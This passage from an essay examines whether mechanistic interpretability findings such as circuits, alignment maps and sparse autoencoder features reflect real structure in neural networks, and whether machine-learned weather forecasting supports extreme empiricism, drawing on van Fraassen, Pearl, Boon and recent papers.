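In this example, only one of the two descriptions survives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the same is true of trained networks. They chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR perfectly.

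The researchers began with the network. They ran every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output, with everything else removed. Of these circuits, 85 still computed XOR without error. They went through each of the 85 layer by layer, listing every way of dividing a unit's activations into off and on that made the unit a logic gate fed by the gates before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

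They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of units that could stand for the gates in each, with interchange interventions as the test. Among the mappings that met a further condition they call minimality, they found 159 with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are too low because Méloux and colleagues left out the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

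Spare capacity seems to be part of the reason a network can have many valid descriptions. When the researchers trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of descriptions fell, at least up to four gates. The problem also appeared in a much larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Since any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

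A realist can explain away some of this variety. Méloux and colleagues count two accounts as incompatible even if they agree on the algorithm and differ only about its location in the network. But if one layer computes OR and the next passes the result on, the result is in both layers. A circuit that works with the rest of the network removed is sufficient for the task, but other parts of the network may be sufficient too. A complete account could include several such circuits without contradiction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is also stricter than the test for circuits, because it requires a match at every layer, not only at the output.

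Two different algorithms that both pass every interchange test are harder to explain away, because these interventions are among the strictest tests the field has. Méloux and colleagues concede that very large language models might differ from their toy networks, but they reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that a single extra unit is a good reason to reject a different algorithm.

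### Maps that can fit anything

In the hand-made XOR network, each gate has its own unit. In larger networks a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into an equal number of new variables. Some of these variables stand for steps in the algorithm. To test the algorithm, researchers replace one of them with its value on another input, apply the map in reverse and let the network finish its calculation.

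Most researchers use linear maps, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of activations, but the definition doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

The XOR network shows the danger. The description with h₁ as the AND gate failed on all six mixtures. On three of them it predicted "on" when the output was off, and on the other three it predicted "off" when the output was on. We can rescue it with a map that leaves the three natural patterns alone, namely (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 3), but pairs off the six mixtures and exchanges the two in each pair:

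- (0, 1) with (1, 0)
- (0, 3) with (2, 0)
- (1, 3) with (2, 1)

Suppose we again start with one input on and set the variable for AND to 2. The new variables are (2, 1), which the map converts back into the activations (1, 3). The output is 3 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −3, which counts as off, as the description predicted. With this map, the wrong description passes every test, although we have not changed the network. A linear map could not do this, since any linear map that leaves (1, 1) and (2, 3) unchanged leaves every other pattern unchanged.

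Sutter and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the steps of the algorithm.
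- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, a map can then use each pattern of activations as a label for the input that produced it. It can assign that input whatever intermediate values the algorithm requires, and convert every mixture into activations that give the required output. The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

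Their experiments show that people can learn such maps. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm works out the order in which the names occur, then uses that order to choose a name. With a flexible non-linear map, this algorithm achieved a perfect score on models whose weights were still random. It also fitted two small models that never learned the task, though less well after training than before.

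With maps like these, a perfect score is no evidence that a network uses the algorithm, and it can't even show where a step takes place. In another experiment, small networks compared two pairs of inputs and judged whether both pairs matched or both differed. With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons seemed to become hard to find in the third layer, but non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer.

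The results are less damaging to linear maps. As the largest language model learned to complete the sentences, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear representations, but they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task.

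In another experiment, the non-linear map scored badly when the test sentences contained only names that had not appeared in training. This suggests testing maps on new names, because a map that describes a step the network really performs should also work for them.

### Features as directions

Researchers who study large language models often don't have a candidate algorithm to test. They start instead by looking for features, in the sense of properties that a network's activity represents. Their best-known tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It converts a list of activations x into a much longer list z, in which nearly all the numbers are zero, and then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum:

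x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b

Each dᵢ is a direction in the space of possible activations, each zᵢ is the strength of that direction on the current input, and b is a constant. Training makes the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible while keeping z sparse. If z₅₀₀ is above zero mainly on percentage signs, researchers call d₅₀₀ the feature for percentage signs. The set of directions is called a dictionary.

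Ayonrinde and Jaburi show that a sparse autoencoder's results depend on human theory, even though nobody specifies which features it should find. Anyone who uses one assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. Some designs keep only the strongest features on each input and set the rest to zero, and people who use them also assume that a feature is seldom both weak and important.

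Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether these assumptions are enough to determine the result. They trained two autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 32,768 features, on the same layer of the same small language model, using the same texts in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed. They then matched the features of the two dictionaries twice, once by the weights that detect features and once by the weights that rebuild the activations, each time making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles.

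Only 42% of the features were shared. Across nine such autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features had only 30% in common. The unmatched features were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it predicted quite accurately when it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to small groups of letters inside longer words.

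Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between larger dictionaries, so adding features does not bring researchers closer to one complete list. Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that features in large dictionaries are often not basic units. They trained another autoencoder on the features' directions and found that a feature for Einstein split into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger dictionary has room for a separate Einstein feature, while a smaller one may have to combine the more general features. They concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find a standard set of units, and recommended choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

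### Evidence that features are real

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature meets all three conditions for a representation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: its activity carries information about the bridge, the model uses that information, and altering the activity can make the model go wrong about the bridge in a predictable way.

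The experiment is good evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour, but not that it is one of the model's basic parts. If the Einstein direction is the sum of the directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", pushing the activations along it also pushes them along those three. Similarly, a person who walks north-east moves both north and east, and the walk does not show which of these directions is basic. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its subtitle, which states that functional behaviour does not guarantee that features are reproducible.

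Some features do recur. Earlier studies of the language model GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder, had found that over 90% of features were shared between seeds. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the older type gives more stable results, and found that features shared by more of their dictionaries were on average easier to describe. There is also some evidence of similarity between different models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks represent things more similarly as they become larger and better at prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest this happens because the networks are all approaching the real structure of the data.

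If the hypothesis is correct, it supports realism about that structure, but it doesn't show that one dictionary is the correct one, just as two surveyors can agree on the position of every house in a town and still divide it into different districts. Features can also recur because of how the autoencoders were set up. One study matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the collection's creators that every autoencoder in it had started from the same random seed, and they think the successful matching probably depended on this.

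### Whether to believe in linear features

Under Quine's criterion, a researcher who says that a model contains a feature for Einstein is committed to the existence of that feature. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders also assume that features are directions, and a sparse autoencoder will return a list of directions whether or not the network represents things that way. If they all rely on this assumption to interpret their results, their agreement adds little evidence that the features exist, just as agreement among chemists added little evidence for phlogiston.

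Some features do not seem to correspond to a single direction. In 2025, Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. An autoencoder could still describe the circle by giving each day its own direction, or by combining a smaller number of directions. Paulo and Belrose suggest that autoencoders trained with different random seeds may settle on different ways of turning such non-linear features into linear ones.

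The assumption has some support from tests it could have failed. For example, interventions on single directions succeeded, and the linear map's score followed the language model's progress. These results justify believing that much of what these models represent is available as directions, but not believing in each entry of a particular dictionary, especially one that disappears when someone changes the seed.

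### Keeping realism by restricting the maps

Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear maps if they have reason to think the features they want are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. The same problem arose earlier for probes, small models that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. A complex probe may memorise the answers instead of finding them in the network, and researchers did not agree on how complex a probe should be.

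A realist can still justify restricting the maps to simple ones without assuming that features are linear, or anything else about how networks represent things. A map with few adjustable numbers has little room to store the answers itself, so if it also works on new names and sentences, the network must be supplying much of the information. This makes realism reasonable about algorithms that pass such tests, but it doesn't show that only one algorithm will pass.

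Researchers might instead restrict the maps for people's convenience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers adopt theoretical assumptions either because they expect them to fit the data or because they expect the results to be easier to understand, and that only the first is a reason to think the results are true. A network might depend on concepts that no human could grasp, which they call alien concepts. The weaker form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that humans can understand most of what matters in such a system's behaviour. They present the principle as a conjecture that mechanistic interpretability needs, but do not argue that it is true.

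### A theory without belief in its parts

In van Fraassen's philosophy of science, *constructive empiricism*, a person can use an explanation without believing all of it. He holds that accepting a theory means believing that it is *empirically adequate*, or right about everything observable, and committing to work with it. Someone can therefore accept a theory about unobservable things without believing that those things exist. If two theories are empirically adequate, it is rational to choose the more useful one.

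In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues apply constructive empiricism to models whose workings people cannot see. They propose building a theory of the model and deriving explanations from it as questions arise. The theory must fit every decision observed so far, predict new ones well enough for the user, and be easy to revise when it fails.

The CoBoT algorithm builds a theory out of boxes. Suppose the lender's formula is secret, and the lender has refused one applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 2, and another with an income of 3 and a debt of 4. CoBoT might draw a box that covers incomes from 1 to 3 and debts from 2 to 4, and label it "refused". If the lender then approves someone with an income of 2.5 and a debt of 2.5, who falls inside the box, CoBoT splits the box into the separate cases it contained and rejoins neighbouring cases wherever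 the new box would not overlap another. The resulting boxes are a useful summary of the lender's decisions, whether or not the lender's computer uses boxes.

But besides empirical adequacy, Müller and colleagues want the boxes to reflect how the model actually reasons, so they draw each box using only the features that an attribution method marks as important. This brings back the problem of the baseline, since changing the baseline can change which features are marked for the same applicant. A strict constructive empiricist could treat the choice of baseline as a matter of usefulness, but someone who wants to know how the model reasons cannot.

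It is also unclear what counts as observable in a network. Müller and colleagues treat only inputs and outputs as observations, but researchers who have the weights can record every activation exactly and repeat any intervention. If only natural inputs and outputs count, an empiricist may accept both descriptions of the XOR network. If interventions also count, the description in which h₁ is the AND gate fails, so the empiricist can no longer accept it. An empiricist who counts all of this as data demands nearly as much of an explanation as a realist does, and withholds belief only from what researchers add to the data, such as gates and features.

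This position suits sparse autoencoders well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a list of what the model truly uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if the ones they have let them predict and control the network. Morrison would call this instrumentalism, though van Fraassen differs from strict instrumentalists in taking claims about unobservable things literally. The position has a disadvantage when two adequate theories make different predictions about untested inputs. An engineer who has to rely on a network in new conditions needs to know which theory is right about those conditions, and the theories' usefulness so far does not settle this.

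### Explanations that arise in an encounter

Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, reject the search for a mechanism hidden in the model. They say mainstream explainable AI assumes that what needs explaining exists within the model, that people can discover at least some of it, and that their tools and their own presence have a negligible effect on it. In their view, an explanation emerges from the model, data, tool, interpreter and setting together.

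They base this on the *agential realism* of the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who drew on Niels Bohr. When light or a stream of particles passes through two slits, it can form a pattern of bright and dark bands, but the bands disappear if the experimenter measures which slit each particle goes through. Bohr concluded that what physicists observe depends on the apparatus. Barad goes further and argues that there is no fixed boundary between the observer and the thing observed until one is established through a particular practice. Barad calls this process intra-action, because "interaction" would suggest that the two already existed separately.

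Morreale and colleagues are right to criticize the assumption that tools make no difference to an explanation. The choice of alignment map determined where an algorithm seemed to be, and the random seed determined whether a dictionary included a feature for Supreme Court citations. Morreale and colleagues recommend interfaces that let people explore several explanations, including contrasting ones. Their example is an imagined program that turns text into music. A researcher could use such an interface to see which features depend on the seed, which can't be seen from a single dictionary.

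It doesn't follow that nothing definite exists in the model beforehand. Measuring the particles in the double-slit experiment changes what happens, but recording a network's activations does not change its output, and anyone can rerun the calculation and get the same numbers. Researchers' tools affect the vocabulary they use to describe a network, and researchers also choose which tests an explanation has to pass. But once they have stated the map and the test, whether a description passes depends on the network, not on who is asking.

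The language models with random weights are the hardest case for this view. The algorithm for choosing between Juana and Kristi did emerge from an encounter between a model, a map and the researchers who trained the map, but it was a bad explanation of a model that could not do the task. Morreale and colleagues need a reason to reject it, and the obvious reasons are that the model fails to choose the right name and that the map stops working when the names change. Both are facts about how the model and the map behave, and they would be true however the interpreter understood them.

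## Weather forecasts learned from data: unstated principles and extreme empiricism

Weather forecasters have had less need to know how a neural network produces its answers than researchers who study how neural networks work internally, because forecasters can compare a forecast with the weather that follows. Since 2021, networks that learn from records of past weather have come to match, and often beat, forecasts based on the laws of physics. Their success seems to support extreme empiricism, the view that data alone are enough for knowledge.

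### Learning the weather from its past

To make a physics-based forecast, forecasters divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and estimate its current state. A computer then calculates the state a few minutes later, using equations for the movement of air, mainly the Navier–Stokes equations, and rules for heat, sunlight and moisture. It repeats this calculation until it reaches the day being forecast.

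Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes an early alternative, a set of 32 neural networks that Jonathan Weyn and colleagues published in 2021. Each network took a few quantities, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, at two successive times on a grid covering the globe, along with some information about terrain and sunlight. It predicted the same quantities for the next two times, and the researchers fed these predictions back in to forecast further ahead. They used almost no meteorology to build the networks. Yet at four to six weeks ahead, when no method does very well, the combined forecasts were only slightly worse than those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the best physics-based models. The European Centre's lead was larger at shorter ranges.

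Later networks became more accurate than physics-based forecasts at those ranges too. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) learned from 39 years of weather data. In DeepMind's comparison, it was more accurate than the European Centre's main forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and time ahead. Its successor, GenCast (2024), produces many alternative forecasts for the same fortnight to show how uncertain the weather is. It beat the European Centre's set of alternatives on 97% of 1,320 combinations. These percentages show how often the networks did better, not by how much. Results for different combinations are also related, since a system that predicts tomorrow morning's temperature well will usually predict the afternoon's well too.

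The European Centre put its own network into daily use in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. It reported that the network was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In December 2025 the American weather agency NOAA followed with a system it had developed from GraphCast. NOAA said this system was better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones but worse at predicting their strength.

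### What a good forecast leaves unexplained

Beisbart considers a scientist who has trained such a network, knows little else about it, and reads off a correct forecast. The question is whether she understands why the weather turned out as it did. Theories of understanding differ, but Beisbart finds several conditions they can broadly share. To understand the weather, she must have an explanation that is correct in its central respects, accept it for good reasons, and be able to use it to work out what would have happened in other circumstances.

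Beisbart then writes the forecast as an argument. One premise gives the present values of certain quantities, and the other states that later values depend on them according to f, the function that the network computes. The conclusion gives the later values. A physics-based forecast is an argument too, but its premises include the Navier–Stokes equations, which also explain how water flows through a pipe. Nobody can tell from the bare statement about f whether it contains a law, a cause or a mechanism. Beisbart concludes that a network may contain an explanation of the weather, but that scientists typically don't know whether it does, and so can neither accept nor use the explanation.

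The scientist could run the network again with different starting conditions to see what would have happened. Beisbart replies that she would then depend on the computer for inferences that someone who understands the weather can make without help. This reply is weak on its own, because meteorologists also need computers to draw conclusions from the Navier–Stokes equations. He argues more convincingly that rerunning the network does not show whether any explanation lies behind its answers.

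Researchers have sometimes found a physical law in a trained neural network. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained one on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had already built in Newton's second and third laws, and a structure in which connections between bodies represented forces, which Beisbart calls "explanation in, explanation out".

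He allows that success over an extremely broad range of cases might show that a network had found the relevant laws, but he thinks the range of present networks is too narrow. Tests on weather networks give mixed evidence. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam changed the starting conditions of Huawei's network Pangu-Weather, for instance by adding a source of heat in the tropics. The simulated atmosphere responded much as meteorological theory predicts. In 2025 Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from another network's training data, and it then failed to forecast the strongest ones. It did better when its training data included strong cyclones from a different ocean. These networks seem to learn patterns that carry over between places, but not equations that hold for storms stronger than any in their training data.

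### Choices that shape the forecast

Even a network with no equations of motion depends on many human decisions about what the weather is and which mistakes matter. People make these decisions before training starts, and the forecast does not show them.

Developers first choose the quantities and the grid. GraphCast works with temperature, wind, humidity and a few others, most of them at 37 heights. Meteorologists record these quantities because meteorological theories connect them. GraphCast's grid boxes are about 28 kilometres wide at the equator, so it cannot represent a single thundercloud a few kilometres across. Its information about sunlight comes from calculations based on the earth's orbit and tilt.

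The structure of the network adds further assumptions. Many networks apply the same weights at every point on the grid, so they treat air over France and Peru the same way unless the inputs differ. This is a modest version of the principle that the laws of nature are the same everywhere. Designing a network to predict six hours ahead from only the last two states also assumes that older weather would add little to the forecast.

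Designers also choose an error measure, which training tries to make as small as possible. Suppose a town has a 30% chance of 100 km/h winds tonight and will otherwise have winds of 20 km/h. If the measure is the average squared error, the best single forecast is the mean:

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 km/h

If forecasts are scored by the average size of the error, the best forecast is 20 km/h. Neither this forecast nor the one that minimizes squared error warns the town of the storm, and the squared-error forecast predicts a wind that the town will certainly not have. Training on squared error therefore tends to produce blurred forecasts with weak extremes, which GenCast avoids by generating separate possible forecasts. GraphCast's designers also gave errors in near-ground temperature ten times the weight of errors in near-ground wind.

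The largest contribution from physics is in the training data. Weyn's networks, GraphCast and GenCast all learned from ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of the world's weather back to 1940. No instruments have measured the whole atmosphere every hour, so the Centre combines the available measurements with short forecasts from its physics-based model. For a single temperature, the simplest form of the calculation is:

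estimate = forecast + K × (measurement − forecast)

K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_m²)

Here σ_f and σ_m are the typical errors of the forecast and the measurement. If the model forecasts 10°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer shows 12°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, K is 0.2 and the estimate is 10.4°C. The thermometer's typical error is large because a reading at one spot may not represent a whole box. ERA5 adjusts millions of values together, and relies mainly on the model where there are no measurements nearby.

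The networks that Weyn and his colleagues designed learned from weather data that had been filled in partly with the laws of physics, even if, as Beisbart writes, the design itself used almost no meteorology. Most networks in daily use also start each forecast from an estimate of the weather made partly with those laws. DeepMind even judged GraphCast's forecasts by how closely they matched ERA5, a dataset of this kind.

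### Forecasts from raw observations

An extreme empiricist could reply that ERA5 is a convenience, and that a better network would learn from the measurements themselves. Aardvark Weather, which a team led from Cambridge published in 2025, makes forecasts directly from the readings of satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons. It outperformed the main American physics-based forecast on many quantities while using about a tenth of the usual data. But its designers trained it to match ERA5, so it still learned from a physical model.

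The European Centre's experimental system GraphDOP doesn't use reconstructions of the weather, either as input or as the correct answer. It learns from past observations to predict future ones, and the Centre's researchers reported useful forecasts up to five days ahead. This is strong evidence that a network can learn to forecast without anyone giving it the equations for the movement of air, directly or through ERA5.

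GraphDOP still depends on other assumptions. Like the makers of brain scanners, the people who supply its data rely on theories of their instruments. A satellite measures radiation, and engineers use Planck's law, a result of quantum physics, to convert the measurement into a "brightness temperature", the temperature at which a perfectly black object would give off that much radiation. People also decide which readings to throw out as faulty, which instruments to include and how much weight to give an error in each.

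### The end of theory

In his 2008 essay *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, argued that scientists had needed models because correlations in small amounts of data might be coincidences. He claimed that massive amounts of data were making the old routine of hypothesizing, modelling and testing obsolete. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," he wrote, in a passage that Boon (2020) quotes at length in *How scientists are brought back into science*.

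Boon traces this conclusion to strict empiricism, a respectable philosophical tradition. Strict empiricists such as Pierre Duhem held that a theory is only an economical summary of experimental results and gives no knowledge of hidden realities. If so, Boon argues, a network that fits the results more closely is a better summary, and it hardly matters that people can't read it. On this view, Robert Boyle could have fed his measurements of gases into a machine and obtained good predictions without a gas law or the idea of a molecule.

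She rejects the conclusion because she thinks this tradition overlooks most of what people do with knowledge. They use it to ask new questions, design instruments and invent treatments, and for these tasks they need knowledge they can follow. Her example of data preparation is the statement that lead melts at 327.5°C. Although it looks like an average of thermometer readings, anyone who accepts it also assumes that each substance has a fixed melting point, that the same conditions produce the same effects, and that the scatter in the readings comes from the apparatus. A machine given only the readings would lack even the information that they were about melting.

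Boon's argument shows that people still need theories, but not that a machine needs them to make predictions. Anderson could answer that a machine might one day design the instruments and treatments too. Boon finds it inconceivable that machine learning will make scientists unnecessary in such work, because every step requires knowledge that people can follow. But this reason assumes that people will still be doing the work. She leaves open whether machines could ever supply knowledge that people can use for it. If they can't, she argues, science could disappear only if machines took over every task that needs knowledge, which she thinks unlikely.

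Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, disputes the claim about prediction itself. The "theory-free ideal" is Andrews's name for the belief that science should reduce or even eliminate the influence of theory on research. Any inference from past cases to new ones needs assumptions that the cases do not supply, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century. Andrews connects this with the "no free lunch" theorems in the mathematics of learning, according to which, roughly, no learning method does better than any other on new cases if we give every possible pattern in the world equal weight.

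Suppose tomorrow's rain depends on whether the pressure is falling today and whether the wind is from the west. There are four combinations, and our records cover three. Two rules fit the records perfectly, but for the fourth combination one predicts rain and the other predicts dry weather. More records of the same three combinations would not help a method choose between them, so it has to favour some kinds of rule over others, for example by assuming that similar days have similar weather.

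Two cases from biology show how such assumptions can help or mislead. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape a protein folds into. Its designers gave it comparisons between related proteins from different species, because parts that change together in evolution often touch in the folded protein. They also wrote error measures that penalised chemically impossible bonds. Biologists also compress measurements of thousands of genes into a two-dimensional picture to look for groups of cells, a method they have praised as free of human bias. When Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a known shape in 2021, the picture hid the shape and showed groups that didn't exist.

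Andrews is right that every learning method makes assumptions. But Andrews counts any prior concept of the subject as theory, which makes the claim easy to defend, and denies that theory and data can contribute in different proportions. The forecasting systems suggest that the proportions do vary, since GraphDOP uses less meteorology than GraphCast, which uses less than a physics-based model. "Similar days have similar weather" is an assumption, but it involves far less physics than the Navier–Stokes equations. Anderson was wrong that numbers speak for themselves, but partly right that people can make good predictions without first finding the laws of their subject.

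Andrews also groups Boon with philosophers who think machine learning is free of theory. Boon writes that nobody needs to supply the learning process with a theory, but the melting-point example shows that she thinks data depend on theory before learning starts. Andrews and Boon disagree mainly about the step in which a machine fits a function to the data.

Yao and Hagar also argue that a trained network may yield several conflicting features, and that scientists hoping to recover a theory from it may not know enough to choose between them. Weyn's 32 networks, for example, started training from different random numbers. If they learned different features, their forecasts alone might not show which features, if any, corresponded to something in the atmosphere.

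### Whether a machine has a perspective of its own

The philosopher Paul Humphreys thought that computers might bring a new point of view into science. People design the hardware and the general form of a network, but the network's internal representations arise in training and may refer to aspects of the world for which people have no concepts. Humphreys argued that this could push people away from the centre of science, since a community can't evaluate work that it can't translate into its own terms. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, calls this new point of view the machine's "epistemic perspective", although Humphreys did not use that term.

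The first of Ratti's two replies is that unreadable representations matter only for some purposes. Biologists who want to know the mechanism of a cancer cannot learn it from a large network whose parts do not correspond to genes and processes. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements, much as forecasters can check a prediction of rain.

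His other reply is that, besides representations, a perspective includes questions, methods and standards, which people choose for the machine. They decide, for instance, whether a system that detects tumours should avoid false alarms or missed cases, and whether "efficient" means using little time or few calculations. In forecasting, people choose the error measure.

This second reply partly changes the subject. Humphreys worried about representations that nobody can read, and choosing the error measure does not make them readable. Ratti accepts that people have only partial control. He adds that the tools also influence their users, because a field that relies on networks may come to value prediction and classification over explanation. This could happen in meteorology if the quickest way to a better forecast no longer requires understanding storms.

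Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) also answer Humphreys in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?* They argue that displacement comes in degrees, and that machine-learning techniques cannot take over creating and testing those techniques or interpreting their results. The first claim fits forecasting well, since networks have replaced the equations in some systems while people still choose the observations and the tests. The second claim is harder to defend, because programs can already search for network designs and run tests automatically. People could delegate much more of this work and still decide what counts as a good forecast.

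If a perspective includes interests and standards, a weather network hardly has one of its own, because its designers set its goal. Humphreys's idea is more plausible as a claim about vocabulary. A network may divide the atmosphere into features no meteorologist would recognise, and another network may divide it differently. Both can still predict rain for the same afternoon, and whether it rains does not depend on the features they use.

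### Different causes, identical data

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical work on cause and effect, thinks networks trained only to fit data lack something more important than readable features. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) contrasts "data fitting" with "data interpreting", which treats data as clues to the processes that produced them. He accepts that evolution may have produced all human knowledge from raw experience, but considers this far too slow as a research strategy. When COVID-19 broke out, for example, people had to act on sparse and unreliable data, and relied on existing models of how epidemics spread.

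His deeper point is that some questions require knowledge of causes. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and they agree 80% of the time. Long records would show these proportions:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 40% | 10% |
| X = 1 | 10% | 40% |

When we observe that X is 1, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Suppose we set X to 1 ourselves. If X causes Y, the probability that Y is 1 is still 0.8. If Y causes X, our action has no effect on Y, and the probability is 0.5. The table is the same in both cases, so we can't learn from it which answer is right, however many records we collect.

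A third possibility is that something else causes both. If a hidden cause Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and X and Y each independently match it about 88.7% of the time, they will agree 80% of the time. Setting X to 1 then leaves the probability that Y is 1 at 0.5. Similarly, low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and helps to bring a storm, so pushing the needle down will not change the weather.

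Weather networks are less prone to this mistake than the example suggests, because they predict later states from earlier ones, and tonight's storm can't have caused this morning's pressure. Their inputs also include many common causes. A network that receives the air pressure as well as the barometer reading may learn that the reading adds nothing. But a network that receives only the reading can still make the mistake, even though the reading comes before the storm.

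### What an empiricist can reply

An empiricist can answer that interventions are data too. Suppose we set X to 1 in twenty trials, and Y is 1 in sixteen of them. That result is about 47 times as probable if X causes Y as it is if Y causes X. This is a good reply to the example. Extreme empiricists only have to admit that they need data from interventions as well as from passive observation.

Pearl points out that researchers need a theory of what each experiment might show to choose which ones to run. They also need to know that they have changed X without changing anything else that affects Y. They can often ensure this by tossing a coin to decide when to set X to 1, though this still requires the small assumption that the coin has no connection with other causes.

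Scientists cannot run a randomized experiment on the whole atmosphere. Beisbart discusses a study in which Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger used a machine-learning model of the earth's average temperature. They ran it once with the influence of human greenhouse gases and once without, and only the first run reproduced the observed warming. This suggests that human emissions caused at least part of the warming. But the inference is sound only if the model tracks the real connection and omits no other cause that was changing along with emissions. Researchers rely on physics to rule out such a cause. Even then, the model identifies one cause without showing how greenhouse gases trap heat.

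The empiricist can also reply that successful prediction may be all that people want. Ratti recounts how two pioneers of machine learning defended this aim. Leo Breiman wanted a function that predicts well, whether or not it shows clearly how the variables are related, and Vladimir Vapnik connected machine learning with instrumentalism. For many decisions they are right. If X is a falling barometer and Y is rain, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the 80% figure, and a causal explanation would not change what she does.

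Pearl could accept this for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. He also reports an exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, about whether causal reasoning is just one more built-in preference that helps a machine learn, like the assumption that similar days have similar weather. Pearl thinks machine learning should instead be a tool for causal reasoning, though on either view the machine starts with something besides data. He thinks people who do not know what a causal model looks like are unlikely to find one in their data.

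Predicting the weather accurately is not enough when people want to change it. Suppose a company offers to bring rain to a dry region by seeding clouds, spraying them with particles on which ice or water can collect. If the company has usually seeded the clouds that looked most promising, a network could learn from its records that rain often follows seeding, and accurately predict rain whenever the planes take off. But the farmers paying for the flights need to know whether it would have rained anyway. To find out, the company could seed a random selection of suitable clouds and compare their rainfall with that of the rest.
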